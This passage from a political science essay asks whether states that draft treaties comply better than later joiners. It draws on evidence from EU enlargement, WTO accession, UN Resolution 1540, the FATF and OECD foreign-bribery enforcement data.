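Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, a conference draft, tested whether newcomers' compliance slackened after entry. Candidates had to adopt a mass of legislation before May 2004, and it would have been hard to scrap later, so any slackening should have appeared first in directives whose deadlines fell after entry. But these directives made up an average of 48 per cent of infringements among both the eight post-communist newcomers and the fifteen older members. The newcomers had voted on some of these directives and inherited others, and Sedelmeier did not separate the two.

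The newcomers' accession treaty also gave the Commission special powers against them for three years, until May 2007. Sedelmeier compared the number of reasoned opinions in 2007 to 2009 with the level in 2005 and 2006. It fell to 58 per cent of that level for the older members and to 79 per cent for the post-communist newcomers, though Poland's rose by 38 per cent. Sedelmeier concluded that the special powers could not account for the newcomers' good records. That seems right, but the newcomers improved more slowly than the older members, as they might if they had lost a little of their motivation.

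Sedelmeier's explanation is that the entry test had lasting effects. Candidates had set up specialised offices to turn large amounts of EU law into national law quickly, and these kept working. Governments had also spent years hearing that good members comply, so criticism for breaches embarrassed them more than it embarrassed older members. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after Conditionality*, found signs that both effects continued after entry. Toshkov (2008) tracked 119 directives in the eight post-communist countries during the enlargement and found that political preferences and government capacity both affected whether a country met the deadline, so the entry test was not the only influence.

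Hungary and Poland are the hardest cases for this explanation. From 2005 to 2009, Hungary had one of the lowest numbers of infringement decisions in the EU. In December 2025 it had 41 open single market cases, the third highest, and Poland was fourth with 38. The European Commission also found that Hungary had the highest share of incorrectly transposed single market directives, followed by Italy and Poland.

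The members' loss of leverage alone cannot explain this. All eight post-communist countries joined on the same day in 2004, but Latvia and Lithuania still have among the fewest cases in the EU. Hungary's record got worse after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010 and began a long quarrel with the EU. Poland was one of the weaker newcomers from the start.

The larger disputes concerned courts, the media and asylum. Candidates had to show that they had stable democratic institutions before they joined, but the EU had few means of enforcing this afterwards. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the members can suspend a country's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the EU's basic principles. For years Hungary and Poland could each block such a finding against the other. The EU had more effect where it could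 back a court ruling with financial penalties. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay one million euros a day in a dispute over disciplinary rules for judges, and in June 2024 it fined Hungary 200 million euros for ignoring a ruling on asylum. Börzel and Sedelmeier argued in 2017 that illiberal governments could defy the EU over democracy while obeying its ordinary laws to keep the benefits of membership. Hungary's figures since then suggest that its compliance with ordinary law has slipped as well.

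The EU also keeps far more power over its members than most international agreements do. The European Commission opened 552 infringement procedures in 2025 and referred 71 cases to the Court, 20 of them with a request for fines, according to Eunews (2026). In an overview of its work in the first seven months of 2025, the Commission reported that governments had settled 95 per cent of cases before a referral. So the newcomers' good records since 2004 do not show that an entry test has lasting effects by itself. Compliance among new members might decline much sooner under an agreement without a court.

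### Paying more to join the World Trade Organization

In 1947, 23 countries negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). For decades a developing country could join the GATT without promising much. Entry became harder after the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that ended in 1994 and created the GATT's successor, the WTO.

An applicant to the WTO now negotiates with any existing member that wants concessions from it, and it cannot join until those members are satisfied. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, report that countries joining between 1995 and 2001 waited a median of 71 months. Members asked them to cut tariffs, end state monopolies, protect intellectual property and publish more about how they made policy. Members also gained leverage because the WTO lets them refuse to apply the agreement to an applicant even after starting bilateral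 talks with it, which the GATT did not allow. The United States did this to Georgia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Mongolia.

Until the end of 1994, a former colony could avoid all this by joining the GATT under the sponsorship of the country that had ruled it. The members could not block its entry or demand reforms. Eighteen countries used this route between 1990 and 1994, so Tang and Wei could compare late joiners that faced a demanding entry test with late joiners that faced almost none. They compared economic growth in developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with growth in developing countries that did not join in those years.

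Growth was faster in the first years after joining than before in 18 of the 25 countries that went through full negotiations, and in 8 of the 17 former colonies with easy entry. In the third year after joining, countries with demanding terms had raised investment as a share of the economy by about 18 per cent. The rise for countries with easy entry was 3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change.

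A government that applies to the WTO may already be planning reforms that would raise growth anyway. Tang and Wei used the long wait between application and entry to check for this. Growth picked up after a country applied, faded, and rose again around the time it joined, which suggests that joining had a separate effect. The date of entry also often depends on other countries. China joined when it did largely because Mexico was the last member to settle terms. The evidence is weaker because 14 of the 25 countries with demanding terms were emerging from communism, so part of their growth may have been recovery from economic collapse. Tang and Wei still found faster growth when they looked at the other countries separately, but it was clear only for about the first two years.

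Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about trade. Some governments joined within days without opening their markets, while others negotiated for more than a decade and had to open theirs a great deal. Allee and Scalera argue that the more a state had to change its policies to join, the more it gains from membership.

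*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimated the trade effects of the GATT and the WTO separately, and found that each was strongest when it had the fewest members and faded to nothing measurable as more joined. If tougher entry terms made each new member more valuable, the WTO's effect should have faded less. Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, also argue that political ties decide who joins, because members have the discretion to recruit friendly countries for foreign policy reasons, including some that are not yet free traders. An applicant with powerful friends may therefore face an easier test.

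Trade and growth are also indirect evidence of compliance. A country could grow because investors liked its promises, even if it later broke some of them. Tang and Wei also excluded rich countries, including many of the GATT's founders. Their study links tougher entry conditions to better economic results among joiners, but it doesn't show whether joiners obey trade rules as well as the founders do.

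### China since 2001

The most disputed case is China, which applied in 1986 and joined in December 2001. It accepted terms that many founders never did. Its agreed tariff ceilings average about 10 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for India and about 30 per cent for Brazil, both founders of the GATT. China also gave up export taxes on all but 84 products, although the GATT allows them, and accepted yearly reviews of its record for its first eight years.

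China cut its tariffs broadly as promised, and it has usually changed its rules after losing a case. WTO judges ruled against its export restrictions on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014, and China lifted both. Counting lost disputes can mislead, because a founder that taxed the same exports would have broken no rule. Some changes came slowly. China lost a case over card payments in 2012, but no American card company received a licence to process yuan payments until 2020.

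The United States Trade Representative told Congress in January 2018 that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on those terms, because they had not produced an open, market-based economy. It complained of subsidies, favouritism towards state companies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. In a policy paper that June, the Chinese government replied that it had fully met its commitments, and cited a fall in its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 per cent.

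Both governments could be partly right, because they were judging different things. The legal scholar Mark Wu argued in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016) that WTO law can deal with some features of China's economy but not with the way the state, the party, banks and companies work together. An entry test can check only what existing members ask about, and in 2001 they asked mainly about tariffs, market access and visible barriers. Founders have broken WTO rules too. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods were illegal. The United States appealed, but the appeals body had stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments to it.

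### Do treaties change states or select them?

Jana von Stein and Beth Simmons debated this in the same issue of a political science journal in 2005, using the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as their example. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international business, such as paying a foreign supplier, without the IMF's approval. Countries could join the IMF without accepting the article and keep their existing restrictions under a transitional clause until they felt ready to accept it, and many waited decades.

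Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII, a promise not to restrict payments, were less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that had not. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein objected that this difference might owe little to the promise itself. The IMF had advised members since 1960 to remove their restrictions before accepting, so the countries that accepted tended to be ones that already complied. Some of their reasons for complying, such as a government's commitment to an open economy, could not be measured. Von Stein's statistical model estimated both which countries would accept and which would comply, and allowed the unmeasured causes of the two to be related. With that adjustment, accepting Article VIII had little effect of its own.

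Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that countries do select themselves, but that von Stein's method relied too heavily on assumptions about unobserved factors. When they paired countries that had accepted the promise with similar countries that had not, those that had accepted still restricted payments less afterwards.

Each method has the weakness that the other was meant to fix. Pairing makes countries alike only in what researchers can measure, so it cannot account for the political will that von Stein points to. Her model can, but only if the unmeasured causes follow a particular statistical pattern. Tang and Wei used a related method to study the WTO and found that this pattern did not hold in their full sample. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on a part of the data where it did. This strengthens their case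 that joining changes states, although they measured growth rather than compliance with a rule.

The dispute matters because an entry test can produce the same compliance record whether it changes states' conduct or only screens them. Suppose twenty states want to join an agreement and eight already follow its rules. If the test only screens, those eight get in. If it also persuades four others to reform, twelve get in. Every member complies in both cases, so the members' compliance rate alone cannot show whether the test changed any state's conduct. A test that only screens leaves out the states whose conduct the founders most wanted to change.

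### Where the records should differ

If this view is right, later members that were rigorously tested at entry should write the agreement into law at least as well as the drafting states, from the day they join. The later members that comply least should be those admitted easily, as the southern countries were to the EU. Later members' enforcement should be harder to predict, because an entry test mostly examines laws and institutions on paper.

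Later members' good records should also weaken after admission, once the existing members have nothing more to offer them. Breaches should become more common first under rules adopted since admission and in areas where the members cannot impose a penalty. The EU's experience fits this only loosely. Most newcomers kept their good records, but they still faced a court that could fine them. The decline should be clearer under agreements that rely on peer review or have no checks at all. Drafting states never had to earn admission, so their records should show no such decline.

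## The case that capacity and pressure matter more than authorship

The first two views explain compliance by how a state came to an agreement, either by writing the text or by meeting conditions for entry. On a third view, these are side issues, and a government complies when its officials are able to carry out the rule and breaking it would have consequences. Later joiners may well comply less, but on this view a drafting state would do no better if its offices were as weak or it faced as few consequences.

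### Unclear rules and weak offices

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the standard version of the argument about capacity. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since it is hard to say, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find the assumption plausible because governments have too little time to reconsider every promise, civil servants follow rules by habit, and a state can decline a treaty that doesn't suit it. When a state falls short, they therefore look first for causes other than a decision to cheat, and they argue that the usual ones are vague wording, lack of means and lack of time.

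Their best example of vague wording is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, a distance that arguably still counted as the edge and arguably did not. The United States did not react, and some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build another radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials eventually acknowledged that this one broke the treaty. Helping to negotiate the clause did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its limits.

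A government's capacity matters most when a treaty regulates companies and citizens. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to keep because power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Governments need the same kind of administration to carry out rules on bribery, cybercrime and exports.

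Rich governments' export controls can fall short too. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where Chayes and Chayes would have expected export controls to be strongest.

Many treaties require changes that take years, so late joiners are more likely to still be making them when a survey is done. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules, longer deadlines, money and technical help to punishment. The Council of Europe's training for cybercrime investigators and prosecutors follows the same reasoning.

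Authorship still has a small place in their account. They cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who wrote that GATT meetings in the 1940s and 1950s resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it, and that breaking rules they had helped to write was bound to embarrass them personally. They also believe that long negotiations can change what a government sees as its interests. But Hudec was describing particular officials over about ten years. If drafters comply because breaking the rules would embarrass them, that effect should fade as those officials retire. This fits Elsig and Milewicz's finding that the number of diplomats affected signature far more clearly than ratification.

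### What easy treaties hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that good compliance records prove little because states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that lost three quarters of their rehearsals have probably switched to easier pieces.

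They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far states have to change their behaviour compared with having no treaty at all. In their model, two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff agree to cut it. Each country gains from the agreement, but in any one period it gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The deeper the cut, the faster the temptation to cheat grows compared with the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will abandon the agreement for a while.

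Two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut unprofitable. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions Downs and colleagues chose, but in general a more demanding rule needs a stronger threat of punishment.

Some well-known treaties required very little. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

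Where agreements demanded more, Downs and colleagues found plenty of deliberate cheating, often by states that had written the rules. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed nearly 36,000. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Rich states were often the main violators of international fishing limits. Weak administration cannot explain this, because they could have afforded to monitor their catches. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

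Their most useful case is oil pollution from tankers. For more than twenty years, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Under rules negotiated in 1978, tankers had to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, owners installed them, and compliance became almost perfect. But the new rule was also much easier to check than the old one, so the case supports Chayes and Chayes on clear rules as well as Downs and colleagues on penalties.

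Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and do not present them as typical, and they concede that any estimate of a treaty's depth is crude. But their point about difficulty matters a great deal for comparing drafting and acceding states, because acceding states have to meet obligations that the drafters chose. A gap in compliance between the two groups may reflect how hard the obligations were to meet as much as how willing the states were to comply.

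Downs and colleagues also suggest that a strict agreement might do better with fewer members if it admitted only states that would seldom be tempted to break it. They leave open whether governments have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

### A rule that fifteen states wrote for everyone

A good test of whether authorship matters would be a rule that most states had to follow but had no part in writing. The United Nations Security Council created one in April 2004, after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology through a network of private companies. Resolution 1540 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* sets out. It also requires controls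 on borders and exports. The Council's 15 members approved it under the part of the UN Charter that lets them bind all member states, and the other 176 had no vote. No state had to join or meet an entry condition for the resolution to apply to it.

States outside the Council objected at first. *Here's how the U.N. is working to stop terrorists from getting weapons* (Early and Nance, 2016) reports that some feared the Council would punish states that fell short, since the United States had invaded Iraq only a year earlier over weapons Iraq was supposed to have. Others objected to the cost. In response, the resolution's supporters offered expertise and assistance and did not threaten sanctions. Fewer than a third of member states submitted the required report in the first year, but by 2016 more than 90 per cent had. South Africa and Malaysia, both early opponents, were by then encouraging other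 governments to take part.

Open resistance from excluded states therefore faded within about twelve years. But a state can submit a report without passing the laws the resolution requires. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, notes that most states still had obligations they had taken no measures to meet, and that 24 had not submitted a first report by 2011. A doctoral dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), assembled data on every UN member from 2006 to 2015 and reported that states had implemented fewer than half of the obligations.

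The dissertation tested Chayes and Chayes's explanation against the one based on costs and benefits, and found support for both. States implemented more of the resolution if they had greater economic capacity and received more foreign aid. So did states with relevant security interests, industries that could contribute to such weapons, or ports through which sensitive goods passed. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, also implemented more. Most of them had no vote on the resolution, so the result counts against the idea that states neglect rules they were excluded from making. The dissertation does not link having sat on the Council in 2004 to better implementation. The Council that year included Angola and Benin as well as the United States and Russia, so even a clear result for its members would be hard to interpret.

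The evidence on good government is less consistent. Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, measured the rule of law by how far people trust banks and contracts instead of holding cash. He found that it did not predict whether a state implemented Resolution 1540, but that implementation by other states in its region did. Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, relied mainly on international governance ratings and found a strong link with both the rule of law and regional implementation. Argentina and South Africa still did much better than his model predicted, and Malaysia did worse. Malaysia's low score also shows that a government's public support for a rule may reveal little about its laws.

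*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) examines whether states without export controls are unable or unwilling to adopt them. In *Enduring Challenges of the Strategic Trade Control Regime*, Thompson (2015) draws on this work to explain how the United Arab Emirates went from no trade controls to some of the strongest in its region in less than a decade. The government was not especially worried about nuclear weapons, but it ran a major transit port and stood to lose Western business without stricter controls. Thompson considers it more important that the country had the money and officials to carry out the reforms, which the vast majority of states without controls lack. A state with only the motive or only the means would probably have done much less.

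All of this evidence concerns legal implementation. There is very little data on enforcement. Thompson cites a survey of 180 states that had reported under Resolution 1540. Only 10 of them provided for regular public reports of violations. Estonia was unusual in publishing even the total number of offences.

Suspicion of outside rules also persists. The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows* calls the lack of capacity in most countries endemic, but it also mentions doubts about the legitimacy of Resolution 1540. Participants in discussions reported by the Pacific Forum (2024) said that Southeast Asian countries were increasingly worried about a return to Cold War-style export controls. The United States has given them some cause for concern. It promotes shared controls under the resolution while increasingly enforcing its own rules on people and companies abroad, according to *Going it Alone*.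 Softer methods will continue as well, since the Security Council has extended the mandate of the resolution's committee until November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

### Pressure by public list

In finance, a small group of states has put much harder pressure on outsiders. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The next year, the G7, eight other countries and the European Commission produced forty recommendations, which the FATF later extended to the financing of terrorism. The FATF has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

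In 2000 and 2001 the FATF publicly named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of them members at the time. By October 2006 it had removed them all, and Russia had gone from the list to full membership in about a year. The FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses by a deadline, and a shorter "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. The FATF cannot fine anyone. Banks and investors apply the pressure, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and more risk. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income.

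In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether this pressure changes laws. She compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF requires. Listed countries did so faster, and she attributes much of the difference to banks and investors. However, the FATF also asks listed governments for specific reforms by a deadline, so some of the extra speed may come from that request and not from the markets. Other governments may have passed the law early to avoid being listed, which would make the list look less effective than it was.

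Changes in the law have not always affected how banks and company agents behave. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them in proportion to the risks they faced.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested the FATF rule that firms that set up companies must find out who their customers are. The rule exists because criminals use anonymous "shell" companies to hide money. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted such a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none.

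Firms in tax havens were significantly more likely to ask than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, both founding members of the FATF. Several of the havens had been on the FATF's first list. The experiment covers only one rule in one industry, but it measures conduct, and it found that later adopters under pressure did better than the states that wrote the rule.

The United States has faced much less pressure over the same rule. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave it the lowest possible rating for failing to ensure that the authorities could find out who owned a company, yet it stayed off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Membership does not always protect a country from grey-listing, since the FATF listed two other members, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa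 in 2023, but the American record suggests that economic power might.

Pressure is a poor substitute for commitment if the strongest states can apply it to others and avoid it themselves. It can also come from a single government, as when the United States prosecutes foreign firms for bribery. A late joiner's good record may then be due more to American prosecutors than to its own.

### Where the three views part

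Under all three views, later joiners may have poorer compliance records overall. The views differ on what happens when we compare states with similar wealth, trade and outside pressure after the same number of years under the rule. If capacity and pressure are what matter, the gap should nearly disappear. If states care less about rules they did not write, some of it should remain. If entry conditions work, it should remain only among joiners that nobody tested at entry.

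These explanations also differ on whether late joiners should lag in passing laws or in enforcing them. States that join for show and states that pass a strict entry test should both have good laws, but only those that join for show should leave them unused. Poor administration should weaken both lawmaking and enforcement, but enforcement more, because investigating a company costs far more than copying a statute. Unused laws in a poor country could be a sign of either insincerity or poor administration. They would be much better evidence of insincerity in a rich country that joined late and has many companies trading abroad.

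If authorship improves compliance, as the first view holds, drafting states should keep their own rules better than similar outsiders do, even when doing so is burdensome. The case for entry conditions doesn't depend on how the founders behave, because they never had to meet those conditions. If pressure matters most, powerful drafting states should break their rules whenever the gain is large and nobody can make them stop.

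## Foreign bribery: the gap after allowing for time and opportunity

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is a good test of these predictions because the OECD publishes how many people and companies each party has punished for bribing foreign officials. The drafting states have punished far more than the acceding states, but most of that gap disappears after adjusting for how much each state exports and how long it has been a party.

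### What the parties promised

Each party must make it a crime to offer, promise or give a foreign official an improper advantage, directly or through a go-between, to win or keep international business. The rule covers only the payer. Under the text published by the OECD, parties must also be able to punish companies, outlaw the secret accounts used to hide bribes, and help one another's investigators without citing bank secrecy as a reason to refuse. Countries whose legal systems do not hold companies criminally responsible may use fines and other non-criminal penalties instead.

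Article 5 forbids parties from letting national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence an investigation or prosecution. The preamble rules out ratifying with exemptions that make one party's obligations lighter than another's. A state that joins late therefore cannot opt out of clauses that don't suit it, whereas many rich countries did so with human rights treaties.

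The drafters were mainly concerned with large exporters. The convention would take effect once five of the ten largest exporters in the OECD had ratified it, if those five accounted for at least 60 per cent of the ten countries' exports. Canada became the fifth to ratify on 17 December 1998, exactly a year after the signing, and brought the five countries' share to 66 per cent.

### Laws before entry

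OECD members and a few invited outsiders could sign the convention until it took effect in February 1999. Since then, to accede, a state has had to be an OECD member or a full participant in the Working Group on Bribery, the committee of parties that oversees the convention. The OECD says a country outside the organisation can begin with "participant" status, which lets it observe some of the group's business and learn what the convention will require of its laws. The existing parties then decide by consensus whether to let it accede. Countries that want to join the OECD must also accede to the convention. Seven of the twelve acceding states are now OECD members, so OECD membership was probably also at stake for many of them.

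This entry condition seems to work well for legal implementation. According to the OECD's list of dates, all twelve acceding states had their implementing laws in force before they handed in their accession documents. Seven of the 34 drafting states (Brazil, Chile, Hungary, Poland, Portugal, Turkey and the United Kingdom) became parties before their laws were in force. The delay was two weeks in Hungary, more than two years in Turkey and three years in the United Kingdom. These dates don't measure the quality of the laws, and the drafting states had fewer foreign laws to copy.

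Croatia improved its criminal and tax laws in 2023, which helped it to accede, and it became a party in January 2024. The Working Group reviewed it that December and, according to the OECD's *Croatia has made progress in implementing the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2024), told it to improve its enforcement. Croatia had been a party for less than a year, so the criticism is weak evidence about its willingness to enforce.

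### How the parties review one another

Every party must go through the same peer review, which the OECD (2024) divides into four phases. In Phase 1, lead examiners from two other parties study the country's laws and its answers to a questionnaire, and the whole Working Group judges whether the laws meet the convention's standard. In Phase 2, the examiners visit the country for a few days to find out whether anyone uses those laws. They talk to prosecutors, police, tax officials, companies and campaign groups. Phase 3, which began after 2009, checks whether the country has corrected the weaknesses found in Phase 2 and looks at its cases. Phase 4, launched in 2016, concentrates on enforcement.

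The Working Group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block the findings. It can have its objections included in the report, which the OECD then publishes. The country has to report back within two years on what it has done. If it has done too little, the group can write to its ministers, send a mission of senior officials or issue a public statement, all of which work mostly through embarrassment.

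According to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of a March 2025 meeting, the Working Group was pressing ten countries for special reports, action plans or explanations, or had recently sent them missions. Eight were drafting states: Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Mexico, Norway, Poland, Spain and the United States. The other two, Peru and Slovenia, joined later. Denmark had to apologise for late reports, and the group judged Poland's action plan insufficient. The share of drafting states on the list (eight of 34) is slightly higher than the share of later joiners (two of twelve), but the newest parties have not yet reached the phases that examine enforcement most closely.

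The results of single-country reviews don't follow the order of joining either. In July 2026 the Working Group commended progress in Latvia, which acceded in 2014, and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia, which signed in 1997 (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*).

Companies hide bribes, so it is harder to find out whether the reviews change what companies do. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used anonymous surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Some companies saw a list of ordinary business activities, and others saw the same list with bribery added. Each company reported only how many items applied to it. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of how common bribery is without exposing any company. After Phase 3 began, bribery fell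 among companies from countries in the convention compared with companies from other countries.

This study is some of the best evidence that peer review affects conduct as well as laws. However, it covers only one host country, Vietnam, and companies from outside the convention may have changed for other reasons. Japan and South Korea, two of the largest investors in Vietnam, both helped to draft the convention, so the study is weaker evidence about companies from states that joined later.

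### Counting the states that have punished someone

Thirty-four governments agreed the text of the OECD convention in November 1997, according to Zagaris's *Twenty-nine Countries Agree on OECD Anti-Corruption Convention and Other International Initiatives Progress* (1997). They were the 29 OECD members of the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia. The U.S. State Department's *Battling International Bribery* (1999) also counted 34 signatories. Some registers list Australia as an acceding state, but it signed in December 1998, a year after the others, and then ratified, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's page *International cooperation on foreign bribery*.

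Ten more states had acceded by the end of 2021, the last date covered by the OECD's December 2022 country table. By then, 23 of the 34 drafting states (68 per cent) had punished at least one person or company for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. Of the ten acceding states, only Israel and Latvia had done so. If the 25 states with sanctions were scattered at random among the 44 parties, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups).

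Counting the states that have ever punished anyone is crude, because Bulgaria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Poland, with one sanction each, count as much as Germany. Counting sanctions would be worse, because the OECD counts each punished person and company separately, so a single scheme can add a dozen to a country's total. Germany accounts for 354 of the 687 individuals sanctioned, and the United States for 155 of the 264 companies.

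The figure for acceding states also depends on which sanctions count. Colombia and Russia had each punished a company in administrative proceedings. Companies in Germany and Italy are also liable under administrative law, but the OECD lists their sanctions as criminal because they arise from criminal cases. Since the convention accepts both kinds of penalty, it is fairer to count both. The drafting states then stay at 23, the acceding states rise to four of ten, and the p-value rises to 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

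The table repeats the comparison in several ways. Each cell shows how many states had punished anyone, and the p-values compare the acceding states with the drafting states in the same row. The drafting states' figures are the same whether or not non-criminal sanctions count.

| | Drafting states | Acceding states, criminal sanctions only | Acceding states, all sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties, end of 2021 | 23 of 34 | 2 of 10 (p = 0.01) | 4 of 10 (p = 0.15) |
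| Five non-OECD signatories moved to the acceding group | 20 of 29 | 5 of 15 (p = 0.03) | 7 of 15 (p = 0.20) |
| Only states with under 1% of world exports | 7 of 15 | 2 of 9 (p = 0.39) | 3 of 9 (p = 0.68) |
| Only states that export no more than Israel | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 (p = 1) | 3 of 9 (p = 1) |
| After about ten years as parties | 13 of 34 | 2 of 10 (p = 0.45) | 4 of 10 (p = 1) |

The second row reclassifies the five signatories that were not OECD members, which probably had less say over the text than the members did. Three of the five had punished someone by 2021, a rate close to the 20 of 29 among OECD members. If influence over the text made states enforce it, these five should have had a record closer to that of the acceding states, but five countries are too few to settle the question.

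Exports make the biggest difference to the gap. Among states with at least 1 per cent of world exports, 16 of the 19 drafting states had punished someone. Russia is the only acceding state of that size, and the other nine acceding states together exported about as much as Switzerland. Among states below 1 per cent, the typical acceding state exported about half as much as the typical drafting state. The fairest comparison is therefore between states that export no more than Israel, the largest exporter of those nine acceding states. Nine drafting states qualify, and only Bulgaria and Chile had punished anyone. The seven that had not include Finland, Greece, Iceland, New Zealand and Portugal, all OECD members when they signed.

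The acceding states have also had less time. By the end of 2021 they had been parties for just over ten years on average, while the drafting states had been parties for just under ten by the end of 2009. In the first official figures, the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery Data on Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2010), only 13 of the 34 drafting states had a criminal sanction. Eleven others had their first recorded sanction later, including Australia, the Netherlands and Spain. It was therefore quite normal for a drafting state to have no recorded sanction after about a decade.

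But the average covers a wide range. Costa Rica, Lithuania and Peru had been parties for less than five years in 2021, too short a time to expect much. Slovenia had been a party for 20 years, Estonia for 17 and South Africa for 14, and none of the three had punished anyone. Time alone cannot explain their records, though small size might explain Slovenia's and Estonia's.

Some signs of a real gap remain. All five sanctions in the acceding states were against companies, and no individual had been sanctioned for foreign bribery itself. After a similar number of years, 12 of the drafting states had sanctioned an individual. The count of sanctions also excludes prosecutions that ended in acquittal. Finnish courts acquitted 18 people and four companies, and Greece and Turkey also had cases that ended in acquittal. If states with either a sanction or a criminal acquittal are counted, the totals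 are 26 of 34 drafting states and 4 of 10 acceding states, with a p-value of about 0.05. But among states that export no more than Israel, the totals are four of nine drafting states and three of nine acceding states.

These figures show that the original contrast, 68 per cent against 20, is not a measure of how seriously acceding states take the convention. The two groups may still differ in their willingness to enforce it, but with only nine or ten states in one group, only a very large difference would show up clearly.

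The data also have faults. Governments report their own cases, and the OECD can check only some of them. Portugal had five sanctioned individuals in the 2010 table and none in the 2022 one. Belgium told the OECD in 2010 that it had convictions but could not say how many, because it had not separated foreign bribery from domestic cases. Russia did not contribute to the exercise in 2016, according to the OECD's note on its methods, so its single sanction deserves little weight. The OECD has since published figures to the end of 2025, and because there are so few acceding states, one or two first convictions could change these results noticeably.

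### Ratings that allow for trade

Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, rates countries by whether they investigate, charge and punish foreign bribery in proportion to their share of world exports. This allows for opportunity more directly than the OECD's totals do. Its latest ratings, *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022), counted only Switzerland and the United States as "active" enforcers. Of the 47 countries and territories covered, 38 had limited enforcement or none.

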